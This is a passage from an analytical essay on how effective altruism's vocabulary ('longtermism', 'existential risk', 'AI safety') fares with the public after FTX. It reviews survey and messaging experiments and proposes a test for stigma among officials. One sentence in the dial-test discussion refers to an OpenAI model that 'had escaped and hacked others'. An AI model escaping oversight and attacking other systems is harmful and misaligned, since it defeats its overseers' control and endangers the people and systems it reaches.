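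Good Ventures partly reversed its position in October 2025, when it became willing to fund work on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work. By then, Open Philanthropy was also working with more donors.

### AI safety and the movement's name

The members who remained in 2024 were fairly committed, and about 86% thought they would probably still be involved in three years, compared with 84% in 2022. People who joined in 2024 rated the community 7.55 on average, well above the average among its earliest members. But newcomers were also happier than veterans in 2022, and the survey missed people who never joined because the scandal put them off.

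The number of respondents fell by about two-fifths, from 3,567 in the 2022 survey to 2,078 in 2024. The total depends on how widely the movement's organizations advertise the survey, so the movement itself didn't necessarily shrink by that much. But average satisfaction may have recovered partly because unhappy members stopped answering.

AI safety seems to have done better than the name "effective altruism". Moskovitz thought it deserved more of his time and attention than before, METR attracted large new funding commitments in 2026, and MacAskill had remarked on how much the subject interested students.

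If new names caused this growth, biosecurity and nuclear groups that dropped the old vocabulary should have grown too. If people were mainly responding to AI itself, AI work should have grown whatever its advocates called it. The few relevant cases suggest that interest in AI mattered more. Longview's fund dropped "longtermism" from its name but is closing at about the same time as the Long-Term Future Fund, which kept its name. MIRI put the claim that everyone will die in the title of a book, and the book reached the bestseller lists. Neutral names may have made it easier for students to join AI safety groups, but students probably looked for those groups because of what AI systems had begun to do.

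## Which words people like and which move them: the experiments

Effective altruists argued for years about whether "longtermism" and "existential risk" put people off, with almost no data on how people respond to the words. Researchers at Rethink Priorities made this complaint in *Testing responses to "effective altruism", "longtermism", "existential risk" etc*, an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. Individual donors, including the team's manager, gave first, and Open Philanthropy paid the rest. One donor worried that people would trust the results too much.

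Rethink Priorities then ran three pilot studies in which people rated causes or names on a seven-point scale from "Dislike a great deal" to "Like a great deal", so 4 is neutral.

### Safety or extinction

In Study 1, about 1,400 US adults read one-sentence descriptions of eight causes that didn't name the causes. For each cause, each person saw either a moderate description or a more controversial one, chosen at random. The moderate description for AI was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The more controversial one was about preventing threats from AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity". People then said how much they would like a movement that promoted giving resources to the cause.

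People generally liked the controversial versions less, but the gap varied a great deal. It was large for digital minds and factory farming, but not visible for pandemics, even though the controversial version mentioned "the destruction of humanity". So mentioning the end of humanity doesn't always put people off. Rethink Priorities thought Covid might have made such language seem less alarmist when applied to pandemics. It did not list AI among the causes with large gaps or among those with none.

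The two AI descriptions also differ in what they propose. The moderate one offers research and regulation, while the one that mentions extinction offers only the prevention of threats. Regulation is itself popular. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* tested several ways of asking likely voters about AI oversight and found support ranging from 59% to 78%. Some people in Study 1 may have preferred the moderate version because it offered regulation rather than because it left out extinction.

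### One description under two names

Study 2 came closer to testing a word on its own. Rethink Priorities split about 2,100 US adults into three groups. The first (690 people) rated only names, the second (696) rated only descriptions, and the third (710) rated the two together.

"Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had the same description, a field that tries to reduce threats to civilization such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology. Each person in the third group who rated this description saw it under one of the two names, chosen at random, so any reliable difference between the ratings would come from the name. The description leaves out the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which is the distinctive part of Bostrom's concept, so the comparison tests how people react to the names, not whether they accept his definition.

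| Name | Rated alone | Rated with its description |
|---|---|---|
| Effective giving, high impact giving | Among the best liked | Behind several other items |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | Just below those two | Well liked |
| Existential risk reduction | Above longtermism | Above longtermism |
| Existential security | Relatively poorly | Better than alone |
| Longtermism | Particularly poorly | Still poorly |

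People rated nearly all the names, except longtermism, more positively with a description than alone. This was mainly because more people gave a neutral answer when they saw only the name. They probably couldn't tell what it meant, so a low score for "existential security" on its own may reflect confusion more than dislike.

In its summary, Rethink Priorities stressed how well "global catastrophic risk reduction" had done, but did not claim that it beat "existential risk reduction" when both had the same description. The study could have missed a small difference. At most about 355 people saw each name with the description. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, groups of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about

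$$2.8 \times 1.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{355}} \approx 0.3 \text{ points}$$

and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. A gap of 0.2 points might matter to a charity that advertises to millions of people, but it would be a poor reason for a research center to change its name.

### Why longtermism came last

Study 3 compared broad ideas with specific causes. About 1,200 UK adults rated names together with descriptions, and Rethink Priorities gave these averages for four of the items:

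| Item | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 |
| Effective giving | 5.65 |
| Longtermism | 4.75 |

Pandemic preparedness was close to the top two, while effective altruism and action on climate change were close to effective giving.

The researchers also estimated how often people would choose one item over another if they had to pick. People would choose AI safety over longtermism about 78% of the time, over effective giving 61% of the time, and over catastrophic risk 51% of the time. They would choose effective giving, the second-lowest-rated item, over longtermism about 70% of the time. Longtermism was rated lowest, but its average of 4.75 is still above the neutral point, so people on the whole mildly liked it.

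The description probably lowered longtermism's rating. It presented longtermism as the view that influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away" is a key moral priority. Someone who doubts that anyone can plan for the year 3000 might give that a low rating without disliking the word "longtermism". The description of catastrophic risk mentioned nuclear war and pandemics, which people already know and fear.

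Study 2 tested the name and the description separately. People rated the description poorly even without the name, so at least part of the problem is the idea or how it was worded. They also rated the name poorly without the description. David Moss, who manages the research team, suggested that the name may be unclear, or that people may dislike an "ism" because it sounds like an ideology.

A description about protecting our grandchildren would probably score higher. But many people who like it might not accept what longtermists believe, in which case the higher score would reflect support for a different idea.

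The survey's format may also have exaggerated the differences. People rated several items in a row, which encourages comparison, but outside the survey few people ever see "longtermism" listed next to "AI safety". Moss said that researchers would have to show each person only one name to estimate how many people would be interested in it on its own.

People also don't always want to learn more about ideas they like. In Study 3, they liked pandemic preparedness about as much as AI safety, but far fewer wanted to learn more about pandemic preparedness. Longtermism came last on this question too. It did somewhat better among younger people, which matters to groups that recruit students, but still not well.

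### What forecasters expected

Results like these can seem obvious afterward. To check whether people could predict them, Rethink Priorities set up six questions on Manifold, a prediction market, and compared the forecasts with results it already had.

| Question | Forecasters' favorite | Actual winner |
|---|---|---|
| Which would people in the UK like more, effective giving or AI safety? | Effective giving (72%) | AI safety |
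| Effective altruism or global catastrophic risk reduction? (UK) | Effective altruism (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| Effective giving or pandemic preparedness? (UK) | Effective giving (62%) | Pandemic preparedness |
| Which would more people in the UK want to learn about, AI safety or pandemic preparedness? | Pandemic preparedness (67%) | AI safety |
| Which term would Americans like more, "existential security" or "global catastrophic risk reduction"? | Global catastrophic risk reduction (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
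| "Longtermism" or "existential risk reduction"? (US) | Existential risk reduction (70%) | Existential risk reduction |

The forecasters got four of the six wrong. If their probabilities had been accurate, they should have got about four right, and would have got two or fewer right only about 9% of the time if the questions were independent. But the questions weren't independent, and three of the four mistakes came from the same belief, that the British public would prefer effective altruism or effective giving to work on specific dangers. Six questions are too few to show that forecasters are bad at this in general, but the result is a reason to be wary of anyone who is sure, without testing it, which name will appeal to strangers.

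*Framing EA* (Moss, 2025) reports a later experiment on taglines for the website of the Centre for Effective Altruism. When 1,453 US adults rated the taglines, those containing "doing good better", the title of a book by MacAskill, did consistently worse. The researchers then showed 1,006 other people two pairs of taglines that differed only in whether they used "doing good better" or "doing the most good". "Doing the most good" won in both pairs by a considerable margin.

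One reader guessed that "better" implies that the audience has been doing good badly. Others pointed out that popularity was not the only consideration. "Doing good better" may have been meant partly to restrain members who try so hard to maximize their impact that they damage their health or neglect other moral rules. Anyone who blames that kind of maximizing for Bankman-Fried's fraud could reasonably think the public had chosen the worse slogan. Moss agreed that an organization should also weigh accuracy and long-term engagement, but thought a tagline mostly affected whether a visitor kept reading.

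### Messages meant to make people act

A campaign needs people to act, and people can like a phrase without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) therefore asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers come from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They believe that AI could cause human extinction and say that early warnings moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail.

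They tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes. The method works like this:

1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
2. She picks the most compelling and the least compelling.
3. She does this 15 times, so she sees each message about three times on average.
4. The researchers score each message by comparing how often people picked it as best and as worst.

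Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, and last or second to last in most other groups.

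This method ranks messages against each other, so a message about extinction could persuade half the people who read it and still come last if the others persuaded more. The respondents were also predicting their own behavior. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme might therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

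Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages are weak because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers concede that they had no direct experimental evidence that any of these tendencies affects how people respond to warnings about AI.

Switching from extinction to jobs also changes the subject, which is a much bigger step than replacing a word. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws passed to protect children or workers, such as mandatory safety tests and independent audits, would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that a campaign might win only age limits for chatbots. Their strategy also makes the worry about honesty more serious than a new name does, because someone who joins to save her job may not know that the organizers mainly want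 to prevent extinction.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, also found the extinction argument weak when it tested 11 arguments about AI in a randomized trial with 3,467 people. According to Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, environmental damage was the best predictor of willingness to act and extinction was the worst. Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, ahead of fear. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports index scores of 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction.

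Jobs might not have come first in the American test if it had included an environmental theme. But extinction did badly in both countries. The British trial also had a stronger measure of action. By the end, more than a quarter of its participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a promise to sign one, although signing takes far less effort than joining a campaign.

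The forum post also compares a London protest about extinction, which drew around 300 people, with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison is unfair to the protesters, because marching for a day takes much more commitment than signing a petition.

Mentioning extinction may work better near the end of a message than at the beginning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which people used a dial to register their reactions to messages as they heard them. One sequence worked with conservative and liberal men and women. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that had escaped and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too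 small to show how voters in general would respond.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Gebru and other critics complain that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across the three topics.

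This is how the headlines about existential risk changed people's answers, compared with the control group:

| What people judged | Earlier study | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Whether AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, weak evidence |
| How likely immediate harms are (1 to 10) | +0.36, weak evidence | +0.07, no clear effect |
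| How big an impact immediate harms would have (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11, no clear effect |

Only the fall of 0.42 points fits the complaint about distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3, whose results make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

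The experiments answer only part of the critics' complaint. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people think about AI, notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A foundation that spends money on one problem has less for another, even though a reader can worry about both at once.

Hoes and Gilardi also found that a few headlines about existential risk made people take it more seriously, at least for a few minutes. A longer presentation may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50%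 to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of the self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to come, so the general public might react quite differently.

These findings are compatible with the poor scores for extinction in tests of action, because people can believe in a danger and still give it little priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Voters who thought extinction likely but did not name AI made up 25% of everyone polled, so only about one in thirteen of those who expected extinction named AI as a top issue.

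### Dislike that FTX can't explain

None of these experiments could show that FTX tainted a word, because so few members of the public know what effective altruism is.

A rough calculation shows how little the scandal could have contributed to longtermism's low score. Suppose that 2% of the people in the British study knew about effective altruism, the top of the range found among US adults. Suppose also that the scandal made every one of them change their rating of longtermism from 7 to 1. The average would fall by

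$$0.02 \times (7-1) = 0.12 \text{ points}$$

Longtermism scored 0.90 points below effective giving, so even this implausibly large effect would explain less than a seventh of the gap. In the same survey, effective altruism scored much higher than longtermism, although its name is far more directly connected to Bankman-Fried.

People's own explanations also suggest that they are reacting to the content. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey in which 59% of people agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, particularly climate change, an objection that renaming the risk would not answer.

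So these samples can show that a word is unappealing, but not whether it carries a stigma among people who know the movement. A congressional aide who has read about the Horizon fellows may react to "existential risk" differently from a random voter.

The closest experiment on how associations affect support for action on AI is about politics in general. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and counted signatures on real petitions. They concluded that politicizing AI makes people harder to mobilize. This suggests that a cause's associations can affect its support, but making an issue political is different from linking it to a discredited movement.

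Some evidence also comes from politicians, though not from an experiment. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes a campaign in which about three full-time advisers persuaded 125 British parliamentarians in sixteen months to sign a statement recognizing the risk of extinction from AI. The word "extinction" clearly did not stop those who signed. But nobody offered a comparable group milder wording, so the campaign can't show whether others refused because of the word.

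### An experiment that could find the stigma

An experiment to detect stigma by association would have to vary the word and the tie to effective altruism separately, among people likely to recognize both. It could work as follows:

1. Recruit congressional aides, agency officials and technology reporters.
2. Write a one-page memo that warns that AI could kill everyone and offers a briefing. Both "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" cover that danger, so the claim stays the same whichever term the memo uses.
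3. Choose one of the two terms at random for each reader.
4. Separately, choose at random whether the memo discloses that a funder linked to effective altruism paid for the work.
5. Record who accepts the briefing. Then ask readers how credible the memo was, who they think paid for it and what they know about effective altruism.

The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share who accept:

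| Term in the memo | Funding not mentioned | Tie to effective altruism disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| "Global catastrophic risk" | 40% | 30% |
| "Existential risk" | 32% | 30% |

In this example, "existential risk" lowers the sender's score by eight points when the memo doesn't mention funding, but has no effect when every reader knows about the tie to effective altruism. That would suggest that readers treated the term as a clue to who was behind the memo. This evidence would be stronger if readers also guessed a link to effective altruism more often after reading "existential risk".

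Other results would lead to different advice. If "existential risk" lowered scores by eight points in both columns, that would mean readers dislike the term itself, and changing it would help even an organization that is open about its funding. If the term made no difference in either column but disclosure still lowered scores by ten points, a new name would not help once readers learned who had paid.

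The experiment would need two more versions of the funding line. One should name a wealthy donor with no connection to effective altruism, because readers may distrust any memo that a billionaire paid for. The other should also mention that the organization once received money from FTX. Without that version, the experiment couldn't distinguish readers who object to the fraud from those who object to the movement's ideas about shrimp.

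Finding enough participants would be hard. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 40% and 32%, researchers would need about 560 people in each group, or more than 2,200 for the four groups in the table. To show that disclosure makes the gap disappear, they would need about 4,300. With 700 participants, they could reliably detect only a much larger change of around 20 points. Asking each person to judge several memos would reduce the number of participants needed, but it would also encourage the kind of comparison that complicates Study 3.

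An advocacy group could avoid some of this difficulty by running the test in its ordinary work. Activists have cooperated with such research before. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with Extinction Rebellion on a randomized trial of campaign messages with more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. A group that already writes to hundreds of legislative offices could choose the term in each email at random and count the meetings each term gets. It should make only true statements about its funding and offer a real briefing, so that it doesn't deceive officials or waste their time.

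Such a test would measure today's stigma, which may be quite different from the stigma in 2023. Since the Trump administration's campaign in September 2026, an aide who turns down a briefing from effective altruists may be thinking of the president's hostility and may not remember FTX at all.
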